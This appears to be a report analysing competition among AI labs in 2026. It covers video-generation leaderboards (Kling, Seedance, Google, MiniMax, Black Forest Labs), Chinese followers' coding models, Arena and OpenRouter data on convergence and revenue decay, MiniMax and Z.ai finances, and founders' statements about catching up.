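Kling's revenue grew quickly and then seems to have stopped growing. Bamboo Works, which covers Chinese companies for investors, reports more than RMB650 million for the first quarter of 2026. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026) gives the figure for the second. Kuaishou's filing also states that Kling was earning at an annual rate of about $500 million in March. Dividing these figures by month gives a clearer picture than the quarterly totals:

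| Period | Kling's approximate revenue per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 average | RMB90 million |
| January and February 2026 | RMB180 million |
| March 2026 | RMB280 million |
| April to June 2026 | RMB280 million |
| July to September 2026 (brokers' forecast) | RMB280 million |

DoNews describes a plateau in the third quarter, but on these figures it began in March. Kuaishou may have calculated the March rate differently from its quarterly revenue, so the exact month is uncertain. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in March, according to Artificial Analysis. The timing suggests that losing first place hurt Kling's sales, though other things may have changed too. For example, the listed price of Kling 3.0 Omni fell from $16.80 a minute in mid-2026 to $8.40 in the autumn, so use could have grown a lot in the third quarter even though revenue was flat.

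Investors still valued Kling at about $18 billion, or 36 times its annualised March revenue. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business all bought shares, even though Alibaba sells competing video generators. The investment raised RMB19.8 billion, less than the RMB26 billion that Kuaishou expected to spend on equipment in 2026, largely for Kling and its other large models, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). ByteDance planned to spend about RMB200 billion, DoNews reports, though that budget covers far more than video.

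The cost has become a burden for the parent company, Kuaishou. Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* reports a loss of RMB960 million for the third quarter of 2026, compared with a profit of RMB4.5 billion a year earlier. Weak advertising and live-streaming sales also contributed to the loss. DoNews reports that several of Kling's senior technical staff had left. Kling 4.0 became fully available only on October 15, too late to affect these results, and management told investors that the release had since raised Kling's receipts.

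### Seedance and the advantage of distribution

ByteDance also makes the Doubao language models, so it isn't a specialist, but it has stayed at or near the top in video for longer than anyone else. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Seedance 2.0 led both of Arena's video boards in spring 2026. HappyHorse was 16 points behind on one board and 10 on the other, and it beat Seedance in three of Artificial Analysis' four categories.

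In mid-2026, the two models tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with 1,211 points each, well ahead of Kling, which was third with 1,099. A lead of that size means voters would prefer either model to Kling about two times in three.

Google had already begun to catch up by then. It released Gemini Omni Flash in May, two months after Seedance 2.0. By August, Seedance 2.0 scored 1,191 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, MiniMax's H3 scored 1,184 and Google's model scored 1,182, a tie within the margins of error. On November 5 a newer version of Google's model took first place on two Arena boards, and Google cut its price by 30%, according to DoNews. The following week Arena ranked ByteDance's two Seedance models sixth and seventh, 凤凰网 reported.

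Which lab counts as the leader also depends on who votes. In spring, Seedance 2.0 led HappyHorse-1.0 by 14 points on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for turning still images into video with sound. By autumn its lead was 79 points on a newer version of the leaderboard, which counted only votes from Artificial Analysis' own evaluators. Seedance's chance of winning a vote between the two rose from 52% to 61%, probably because the voters or the test images had changed. Many of the leads in these case histories are smaller than that change.

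ByteDance's distribution is harder to copy than its Seedance model. The company put Seedance into CapCut, its video-editing app, which reportedly has 736 million monthly users on phones. A rival with an equally good model still has to persuade editors to leave the program they work in. This fits the expert advice Lieberman describes, that established firms with strong distribution are best placed to follow. DoNews puts Seedance's penetration of China's short-drama industry, which makes serials for phones, at nearly 95%. That figure presumably counts every producer that uses Seedance at all, so many may also use Kling.

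### OpenAI's exit and the specialists that never led

OpenAI entered the same market but announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video service. Daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, or more than $2 per daily user. OpenAI reportedly moved the computing power to coding and business products.

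Sora's quality explains at most part of this failure. Sora 2 was ninth in the mid-2026 ranking but only 19 points behind Kling, which was third, so voters would have chosen Kling's clip over Sora's about 53 times in 100. Kling earned its money from business customers and professional creators, while much of Sora's use came through a consumer app. OpenAI also had more profitable uses for its chips than video, an alternative that a company selling only video doesn't have.

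Case reports are biased towards successful companies, and rankings partly correct for this because they also include less successful ones. Three video specialists, Vidu, PixVerse and Lightricks, all had models in the mid-2026 ranking, and the best of them was tenth. The American video specialists Runway and Luma did worse in August 2025, when they ranked 22nd and 24th. Those two results are a little unfair, since the ranking used Luma's first Ray model, and Luma had released Ray 3 by early October.

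These firms have attracted investors without leading their field. Runway and Luma were both in talks over multi-billion-dollar funding rounds when they ranked so low, and DoNews reports that Vidu's developer has raised $500 million. Some investors may value the firms' customers or technical staff, and others may be making a mistake.

Specialists that closed before releasing a competitive model are missing even from the rankings. If 20 labs specialise and three lead for a while, a reader of company profiles will probably hear about those three, though the other 17 could have had equally good plans. Golder and Tellis corrected a similar error in studies of older industries, but nobody appears to have done the same for AI companies. The cases can therefore show how a specialist may win or lose a lead, but not how likely a new specialist is to succeed.

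### Several winners in late 2026

By autumn 2026 no single company led in animating a still image with sound. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* had five developers within 13 points of one another, with a margin of error of about 16 points for each model:

| Model | Developer | Rating | Listed price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | MiniMax | 1,140 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max | Black Forest Labs | 1,138 | $2.55 |
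| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1,138 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Google | 1,132 | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1,127 | $12.00 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | 1,004 | $8.40 |

Kling ranked 17th, but with a model from February. The ranking didn't list Kling 4.0 by name, so it doesn't show whether Kuaishou had caught up again.

Black Forest Labs is the most encouraging case for a small specialist. After OpenAI and Google beat it in images, it moved into video. Its FLUX 3, released in July, scored 1,086 and cost $17.40 a minute. FLUX 3 Max followed in October, scoring 52 points more and costing 85% less. A specialist can evidently match much larger companies in a related field, at least for a few weeks. The company's spending is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the price is low because the model is efficient or because investors are covering the company's losses.

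MiniMax's H3 is open-weight, so a new video specialist could start from it and pay only for the extra training. That would make entry much cheaper, but it would also make it harder for anyone, including MiniMax, to stay ahead on quality alone.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 at coding

Two general models from Chinese followers also drew press coverage for their performance in single fields in mid-2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, one day after US restrictions led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg Intelligence found that GLM-5.2 had topped the global ranking in agentic coding, though *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, which reports the finding, doesn't clearly identify the ranking.

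Other evidence puts GLM-5.2 slightly lower. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, noted that it ranked second on Arena's web-development board, behind Fable 5. He was impressed because GLM-5.2 can't take images as input. While Fable 5 was suspended, GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked model on that board that customers could use. By the end of July it had fallen to seventh, 119 points behind the leader.

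Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reports that on July 16, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took the lead on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, which tests how well models build web pages and other interfaces. It scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's previous model had ranked 18th. K3 beat Fable 5 in five categories, including marketing pages and data displays, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*.

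Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, as Willison recorded. In the week ending August 2, it led the front-end board with 1,705 points to K3's 1,676, according to 凤凰网. K3's lead had lasted between eight and 17 days. Axios had reported at K3's launch that Anthropic was already working on Opus 5, so the company didn't build it in response to K3.

凤凰网 reported that by late November K3 was 23rd, 164 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. K3's rating had fallen by only 18 points since early August, so most of the change came from better rivals. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro was 17th.

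Comparisons with K3 can be used to estimate how far Moonshot had fallen behind in front-end coding, the field it had led. Opus 5 was 29 points above K3 in early August, and K3.1 Pro was 25 points above K3 in late November, about the same given the margins of error. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after Anthropic released Opus 5, so its lag was roughly three months.

### Specialisation or a by-product of catching up?

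A specialising lab would be expected to accept weaker results in other fields and defend its lead in its own, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai clearly did so. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than the same-sized GLM-5.1 on its broad Intelligence Index, so Z.ai had evidently improved more than web design. GLM-5.2 also can't process images, including screenshots of web pages, which would be an odd limitation if Z.ai aimed to specialise in web design.

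The 11-point index gain is limited evidence of broad improvement, because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index. A model that improved by 19 points in those areas and nowhere else would have gained the same amount overall. GLM-5.2 also used about 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for its predecessor, which may explain some of the gain. DeepLearning.AI describes the model as designed for coding and long agentic tasks. Z.ai probably gave coding priority within a general model.

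K3's results were similarly uneven. In early August it ranked second on Arena's front-end coding board but 13th on its general text board. Anthropic's models also rank differently on the two boards, though Anthropic is not a web-design specialist. In late November, Fable 5.2 was first in front-end coding and eighth in general text. Moonshot presented K3 as a general model and acknowledged that it trailed the strongest closed models overall.

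In early August, models from other Chinese followers also ranked highly in front-end coding, with Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek holding four of the top eight places. The simplest explanation is that front-end coding is relatively easy for followers, perhaps because a lab can generate many web pages and quickly see which ones work. These first places therefore seem to be by-products of catching up, helped by an emphasis on coding that the American labs share.

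Another report said that a new model from Zhipu (Z.ai) rivalled Anthropic's Mythos at finding security bugs. In UnHerd (2026), Miquel Vila similarly warns that a strong result on one benchmark doesn't put a company in the lead. Such a result can still matter a great deal to customers who need only that skill.

### What helps a lead to last

None of the leads in these cases is known to have lasted two years, and the best-measured ones were much shorter:

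| Lab and field | First place began | How long it lasted | Who took over or drew level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, images | 2024 | Less than two years | OpenAI and Google |
| Kuaishou, video | December 2024 | At most eight months | ByteDance |
| Kuaishou, video | October 2025 | At most six months | Alibaba and ByteDance |
| ByteDance, animating images with sound | Spring 2026 | Four to seven months | MiniMax, Black Forest Labs and Google |
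| Moonshot, front-end coding | July 2026 | Eight to 17 days | Anthropic |

The leads in images and video lasted longer than Moonshot's in coding. Images and video require different models from text, so a general lab couldn't overtake the specialists just by improving its chatbot. It first had to decide that the field was worth the cost. Labs that specialise in coding lack this protection, because every leading lab is trying to improve at coding. When OpenAI closed Sora, it moved some of the computing power to coding.

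A field stays open only while all the large companies neglect it. OpenAI's exit from video removed one rival, but Google released Gemini Omni Flash two months later and topped two of Arena's leaderboards by November. Chinese companies as a group have held their position in video better than any one of them has. They had 14 of the top 20 text-to-video models in August 2025 and five of the top ten in February 2026, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*.

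Private data may have helped too. Kuaishou and ByteDance run enormous short-video apps, and Google owns YouTube. But ByteDance hasn't disclosed what it trained Seedance on, so outsiders can't tell how much its own videos contributed. MiniMax and Black Forest Labs had caught up by late 2026 without owning a comparable video platform, so if private video was a major advantage, they had found a way to overcome it.

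Customers may stay with a product for reasons that blind votes don't capture. Seedance 2.5 and FLUX 3 Max had the same rating in the autumn, but Seedance's listed price was 13 times as high. DoNews argues that creators should count failed attempts in the cost of a clip, which could make an expensive but reliable model the better choice. The cost of a usable minute is

listed price per minute / share of clips that are usable.

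If 80% of Seedance's clips were usable, a minute of usable video would cost about $43. FLUX 3 Max would cost that much only if about 6% of its clips were usable, which seems unlikely because voters like the two models equally well. Seedance's customers are more likely to be paying for longer clips, editing controls or the convenience of having it in CapCut. Some may also pay much less than the listed price.

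A low price alone has done little to protect a lab's lead. K3 lost first place to Opus 5 even though it cost 40% less per token. By late November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash matched K3's front-end rating at one twenty-fifth of its output price. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 cost the same as K3.1 Pro and ranked 14 places higher. A lab that competes on price has to keep cutting its prices, which is easier for a company with cheap computing or another source of income.

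Control is a more lasting reason to choose a follower's model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access to the best model on Arena's web-development board, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Any open-weight model gives customers the same security, so they can switch to another company's as soon as a better one appears.

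## Rankings and usage data on convergence and specialisation

Rankings and usage records are better evidence than case histories of how labs usually respond to competition and of what customers choose. They cover hundreds of models, including many that never led a field, whereas case histories cover the few labs that led one for a while.

### A theory of competition over several skills

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, begin with a theory of how labs compete in rankings. Each lab divides its investment among several skills, and its methods determine how much ability it gets for the money. Voters then compare the labs' models, as they do on Arena. Each lab chooses the investments that maximise

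average chance of winning a comparison − cost of investment,

where each skill counts according to its weight in the ranking.

Labs with the same methods face the same choice, so the theory has a stable outcome in which they build identical models. Labs can stay different if each has a comparative advantage, with methods that favour a different skill. The paper's simplest example has two labs and two equally weighted skills, here called coding and writing. Lab A is better at developing coding and lab B at developing writing. A lab that invests *x* in its strong skill gets ability log(1 + *x*), while the same investment in its weak skill gives a quarter as much. Each unit of investment reduces a lab's payoff by 1/18, on a scale where winning every comparison gives a payoff of 1.

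Suppose A puts one unit into coding, B puts one unit into writing, and neither invests in anything else. Each lab has ability 0.69 (the natural log of 2) in its own skill and none in the other. A then wins two-thirds of the coding comparisons and a third of the writing ones, or half overall, and so does B. To see whether A would want to change its plan, multiply the three factors that determine its gain from investing slightly more:

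| A's next investment | Weight of the skill | Extra wins per unit of ability | Ability per unit invested | Gain per unit invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| Writing | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/4 | 1/36 |

More coding would only break even, and writing would recover half its cost, so A keeps its plan. By the same reasoning, B keeps its plan too.

In this example, specialisation lasts only while each lab's methods are at most half as productive in its weak skill as in its strong one. If A learned enough from B's papers to pass that point, it would start investing in writing too. If both labs became fully productive at both skills, under the same formula each would invest 1.25 units in each skill. That is two and a half times as much in total as each invested as a specialist, and each would still win half of the comparisons.

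However, labs can build similar models with different methods. In a second example, two labs with very different methods end up with a nearly identical balance of skills, because one skill counts for 65% of the ranking and both find a way to improve it. A Chinese model with the same strengths as Claude is therefore weak evidence of copying.

In the theory, labs never settle into a stable pattern if returns to investment never diminish and voters nearly always notice the better model, because a lab that is behind can always gain by leapfrogging the others. With diminishing returns, the labs draw level over time if each lab's improvement in a skill is at least a fixed fraction of its gap to the leader, and if further investment eventually brings every lab very little. In the simplified spillover model, the gap never closed because the leader kept up its pace.

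### Catching up on Arena

Raman and colleagues compared this theory with Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight categories, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and long questions.

The test for catching up covered 106 occasions on which one of 12 labs replaced its top-rated model. When a lab's gap to its best rival in a category was 10 points larger, its next release tended to improve by 4.8 points more in that category, after allowing for the lab's usual progress there and general progress that quarter. The relationship was positive for ten of the 12 labs. Most labs therefore tended to improve most where they were weakest, which is what fast followers would do and the opposite of what a committed specialist would do.

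A release may close less than half of the gap despite this estimate, because the rival may have improved too. Part of the estimate could also be a statistical illusion. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and so does its successor's improvement. Raman and colleagues checked this using raw votes and found that chance would produce a slope of about 1 point per 10, well below 4.8. The slope rose from 4.6 points per 10 in 2025 to 8.5 in 2026. Labs may be getting quicker at repairing their weaknesses, though the 2026 figure comes from only 41 releases.

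The labs still kept some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues measured these by subtracting each lab's overall level and each category's general level from the ratings. By this measure, specialisation rose and then fell, but 29 of the 104 lab-category pairs remained relative strengths or weaknesses in every quarter. Cohere, a Canadian lab, was always better at creative writing than its overall level would suggest. Anthropic was always worse in English than its overall level would suggest, though its English rating could still have been the highest of all.

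Chance is unlikely to explain all 29 unbroken runs. A lab's top model often stays the same from one quarter to the next, so the quarters are not independent. But even if each lab had only four independent results, random signs would give about 13.

Meanwhile the field became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. A longer list of models would narrow these gaps even if no lab caught up. The number of labs within 100 points of the leader is more informative. It grew 2.4-fold, although new entrants contributed to that too. As with other Arena results, the crowding may be less pronounced on hard tasks.

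Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused these patterns. Their theory assumes that labs care about how often they win and not about their rank, and the researchers point out that differences in ratings may not matter much to users. The results also provide little evidence about true specialists, because all eight categories are things a general chatbot does, and a voice company like ElevenLabs doesn't appear in them. General labs seem to converge in overall quality while keeping modest strengths of their own.

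### Traffic and money on OpenRouter

The same paper matches the ratings with usage on OpenRouter from January 2025 to September 2026. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the tokens. This cutoff is a generous definition of the frontier, since the leader would win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points below it. OpenRouter's customers accept a model somewhat worse than the best but mostly avoid one that is far behind.

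Traffic also spread over more labs. Raman and colleagues measured this by the effective number of labs, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. A market that two labs split 80–20 has an effective number of about 1.5, and a market of four equal labs has four. This number grew 2.7-fold on OpenRouter between January 2025 and August 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) gives two examples of how quickly newcomers can gain traffic. Xiaomi launched its MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they had nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and it was in the top three by the end of that month.

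Revenue is much more concentrated than traffic. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates each model's weekly revenue on OpenRouter by multiplying its tokens by its list prices. Anthropic earned the most in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026. Near the end of that period, the effective number of labs by revenue was about three. A follower can therefore have a large share of the traffic but a small share of the revenue.

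OpenRouter is not representative of the wider market. Its customers are mostly software developers who use it because it makes switching easy, and its largest applications are mostly coding agents and general-purpose agents. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Doubao directly. Zhang and colleagues regard OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, so its figures probably overstate how readily a typical business would move to a cheaper Chinese model.

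### How quickly a model loses its customers

On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the loss to newer models from rivals. The lab's own newer models account for between a tenth and a third, depending on the method, and price cuts on older models explain almost none of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had over 80% of paid revenue in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released the next version, it had about a quarter of that share left.

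A model can lose share without losing much income. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had shortly after launch. But a lab that relied on that growth would lose income when the market slowed.

The speed of the decline depends on what customers use the model for:

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier model's share to halve |
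|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measured decline |

Programming is the largest market, but a lead there is worth the least after a few months. A specialist might do better in health or translation, where customers are slower to leave, but those markets are tiny on OpenRouter. The figures describe general models used for these purposes, so a specialised product might keep its customers for more or less time. Translation also looks stable partly because adoption was slow, with customers still arriving through much of a model's first year.

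A lab's underlying ability outlasts any single model because the lab carries its methods and data into the next one. When a release put a lab further ahead of the five leading labs' average, about two-thirds of the gain remained after six months and two-fifths after a year. These estimates have a wide margin of error, but they help explain how Anthropic stayed first in revenue while its individual models lost their share so quickly.

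### The effect of better open-weight models

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how far the best open-weight model trailed the frontier, measuring capability in standard deviations across the models on sale. The gap shrank from 0.76 standard deviations in early 2024 to 0.39 in spring 2026. At the frontier's pace of about one standard deviation a year, the lag fell from nine months to four and a half, close to Epoch AI's four-month average for 2026.

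They then calculate how the narrower gap should affect the closed labs, assuming that customers who don't choose a closed model use an open-weight alternative. That alternative's share of the market would rise from 19% to 39%. Any closed lab that stopped improving would also lose share faster. Even if all its closed rivals stopped improving too, it would lose about 66% of its share each year to the open-weight alternative, up from 41%.

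These figures are projections, and past data do not yet support them. The share used to represent the alternative in the data fell from an average of 27% up to May 2025 to 15% afterwards, even though open-weight models were catching up. This is probably because it consists of free services, small models and anything that could not be matched to a test score, while paid versions of the main Chinese models are counted as ordinary competitors. The theory gives a reason to expect more pressure from open-weight models, but this measure cannot show whether that pressure has begun.

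### The price of being a few months behind

The same estimates give a rough answer to whether a follower can make up for its lag with a discount. One standard deviation of capability multiplies a model's share of tokens by about 15. A model that trails by 0.39 should then get 34% of the tokens of an otherwise identical frontier model at the same price. How much a discount helps depends on *λ*, the sensitivity of demand to price:

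follower's tokens / leader's tokens = 0.34 × (leader's price / follower's price)^*λ*.

Zhang and colleagues had no experiment that varied prices at random, and their various methods put *λ* anywhere from 0.69 to about 2. The table uses 0.69 and 1.87, their estimate from the prices that profit-seeking labs choose. All amounts are percentages of the leader's:

| Follower's price | Tokens, if *λ* is 0.69 | Revenue | Tokens, if *λ* is 1.87 | Revenue |
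|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 28% | 126% | 63% |
| 25% | 89% | 22% | 459% | 115% |

If customers are not very sensitive to price, every discount reduces revenue. If they are sensitive, a follower that charges a quarter as much as the leader can earn slightly more revenue, but it has to process more than four times as many tokens. A lab that is short of chips could not process that many, and even a lab with enough chips might not make a profit.

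A moderate discount may not attract many customers anyway, because the market price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year, or about 37% in four and a half months. A follower that far behind therefore needs a discount of more than a third just to match the market.

36Kr's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) reports that Z.ai's prices for developers rose by about 83% in the first quarter of 2026, while usage grew by about 400%. Z.ai's overseas subscription came close in price to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Demand for coding agents was growing rapidly and Z.ai's models were improving, so the growth in usage doesn't prove that customers ignore price. But it shows that a follower with a good enough model doesn't always have to charge low prices.

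### Revenue and losses at MiniMax and Z.ai

Both listed followers grew quickly in the first half of 2026 and lost a great deal of money. The MiniMax figures below come from Bu (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, and the Z.ai figures, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, from Yang (2026), in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*:

| First half of 2026 | MiniMax | Z.ai |
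|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $117 million | $142 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 283% | 400% |
| Gross profit, as a share of revenue | 18% | 26% |
| Research and development | $297 million | $318 million |
| Net loss | $358 million | $309 million |

Excluding share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the accounting value of its financial liabilities, MiniMax's loss more than doubled to $293 million. Its net loss, which includes those items, was 11% smaller than a year earlier and makes its finances look healthier than they were.

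Revenue at MiniMax and Z.ai has risen sharply since June. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) puts MiniMax's annualised revenue at $800 million in August. Z.ai's had reached $1.8 billion by early September, according to Wallstreetcn's report on an analyst call, more than six times the rate implied by Z.ai's first-half accounts. Much of that difference must be growth, but Z.ai's figure counts annualised orders as its managers define them, and the revenue the company eventually reports may be lower.

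Z.ai went from $100 million to $1 billion in annualised revenue in five months, according to 36Kr, while Anthropic took 15. The comparison favours Z.ai because it was selling into a much larger market by then. Z.ai was 17 months behind Anthropic in revenue, according to a Wallstreetcn headline about an earlier call. Chinese models trail by about six months on Epoch AI's index, so the revenue lag is nearly three times as long.

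Publishing its models has cost Z.ai some of this income. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, Z.ai had enough chips to handle only about 10% of the requests for it, and most of the rest went to other companies running the published model. Z.ai has since signed revenue-sharing agreements with several cloud companies, and it now requires the largest ones to get a licence for its best model. It has not disclosed its share of the revenue. If other companies handled the remaining 90% of requests at the same prices and gave Z.ai a fifth of their revenue, Z.ai would earn 2.8 times as much from the model as it did from serving 10% alone.

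MiniMax pursues both strategies, so its sales allow a comparison within one company. Sales of its models to developers and businesses grew eightfold in a year to $74 million, while sales of its consumer products, which include the Hailuo video generator, doubled to $43 million. General models were therefore the faster-growing business, though from a much smaller base.

ByteDance's results are more favourable to specialised products. 36Kr reports that Seedance 2.0 was earning nearly RMB1 billion a month in mid-2026, or about $1.8 billion a year. That was well above Z.ai's total at the time and more than three times Kling's. Most specialists could not expect the same, because they lack ByteDance's distribution.

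### Who profits from following

Customers gain most clearly because they get capability that was at the frontier a few months earlier, usually at a lower price. Cloud companies that run open-weight models also do well because they earn revenue from the models without paying to train them.

Following brings the labs revenue but does not yet cover its costs. In the first half of 2026, gross profit covered 12% of Z.ai's research and development spending and 7% of MiniMax's. With the same margins and research spending, Z.ai would need about $2.4 billion in annual revenue for gross profit to cover its research, and MiniMax would need $3.3 billion. Both would need more to cover sales and administration.

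Z.ai could reach that level fairly soon. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*, reports that Z.ai raised its end-2026 target for annualised revenue to $3 billion after new financing eased its chip shortage. But its research spending will rise too. Z.ai plans to put about RMB30 billion of the new money into computing, with 40% of it for training and research. That share is nearly six times its total research and development spending in the first half, although the chips should last for several years.

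Investors' returns on Z.ai have depended on when they bought. The shares began trading in January at HKD116 and peaked at HKD2,980 in June, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). They closed at HKD740 on September 17, more than six times the starting price but about three-quarters below the peak.

Companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi can more easily afford to follow the leading labs, because they have other income and can use their models in their own products. MiniMax and Z.ai have to sell theirs, mostly to developers who can leave within weeks. They can probably keep growing while a few months behind, as long as investors cover their losses and demand for AI keeps rising. If the funding or the growth in demand stops, sales of discounted models that trail the leaders are unlikely to pay for the next model.

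## What lab leaders and governments say they are pursuing

Founders usually describe their strategy to people whose money or permission they need, so their statements are weak evidence of what they intend. The statements are more useful when they contain a forecast others can check, or when they are awkward for the speaker.

### A plan to follow within six months

*Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu and Han, 2025), an early 2025 cover story in the business magazine Caixin, draws on interviews with the founders of several Chinese start-ups. StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, gave an unusually plain account of fast following. He said OpenAI could risk exploring several technical routes, but a Chinese lab with few chips could not. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but each release proved that an approach worked. StepFun therefore planned to catch up within six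 months, secure its position, and then innovate by building its models into applications.

StepFun has carried out the last part of this plan more visibly than the first. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai made the Chinese models that have since come closest to the frontier. In January 2026 StepFun raised $717 million and appointed a new chairman, Yin Qi, to bring its models to consumer devices, Caixin reported. In July it launched a smartphone with its own operating system and AI agent, according to Caixin's *StepFun Aims to Bring AI to the Masses With Smartphone* (2026). The move into devices could be the third stage of Jiang's plan, or a retreat from competing on models, where StepFun wasn't winning.

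Other founders made fairly accurate forecasts. Ru Liyun of Baichuan, the medical AI company, told Liu and Han that China might need six months to a year to match GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. CAISI later judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched it after eight months. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, estimated that Chinese companies were six months to a year behind OpenAI in technology and up to two years behind in commercialisation. Z.ai's revenue later trailed Anthropic's by 17 months. Yan's first financial goal was for each product line to break even before research costs. MiniMax as a whole was close to that in the first half of 2026, when its adjusted loss roughly equalled its research spending.

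Claims about cost have held up less well. *China's DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up* (Liu and Cheng, 2025) quotes an unnamed Chinese entrepreneur who said that followers could replicate 90% of a leader's results at 1% of the cost. Even R1, the best-known low-cost model, took roughly a tenth of o1's estimated training compute, not counting DeepSeek's experiments.

Two of the start-ups in the cover story chose to specialise. Baichuan picked finance, education and healthcare, partly because it saw little competition in medical models. 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, first offered shops AI-generated hosts for live-streamed sales. Lee said in an interview carried by DoNews that the company now works more like a consultancy, helping companies reorganise around AI and taking most of its fee from the extra business that results. He still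 expected the main research breakthroughs to come from America.

### What "months behind" means inside the labs

The researchers who spoke to AI Proem in Beijing attributed the lag largely to waiting a month or two for American labs' exclusive rights to expert data to expire. Epoch AI allows about three months for training a new model, so the total lag would be four or five months, close to several of the measured lags. One source said that months of in-house experiments could still produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next open release.

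If this account is right, followers should catch up fastest in skills that post-training improves, such as using software tools, and more slowly in whatever depends on pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gains in multi-step computer work fit this prediction, though Moonshot's own reinforcement learning could also explain them. The followers must also be doing more than waiting for DeepSeek, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both got further than DeepSeek V4 Pro in AISI's simulated network attack.

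Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that Chinese teams are confident of mastering pretraining within months, even though it is hard, because others have shown that it works. Few want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, he said, because nobody knows whether an attempt will succeed. He attributed this caution to China's culture and its economic and business environment, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the discussion, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

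At the same event Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, blamed a shortage of compute. He said that meeting delivery requirements used up most of his team's compute, while American labs put huge amounts into next-generation research. He gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. By contrast, MiniMax and Z.ai spent several times as much on research compute as on running models for users, according to their accounts. But Alibaba also has a large cloud business to supply, and Lin may have counted training the next product as delivery.

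### Tang Jie's two forecasts

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told the January summit that the gap with America "might still be widening". He said people were excited by China's success with open models, but that this was a poor guide to the gap because most American models were closed. His admission is more believable because Z.ai had listed on the stock exchange only days earlier, which gave him good reason to sound confident.

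By June, Tang sounded more optimistic. Tom's Hardware reported that when Elon Musk predicted China would probably have a model in the class of Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gives Tang's deadline as the end of 2026. This optimism doesn't necessarily conflict with his earlier statement, because a follower can match one particular American model fairly soon while American labs move further ahead with newer ones.

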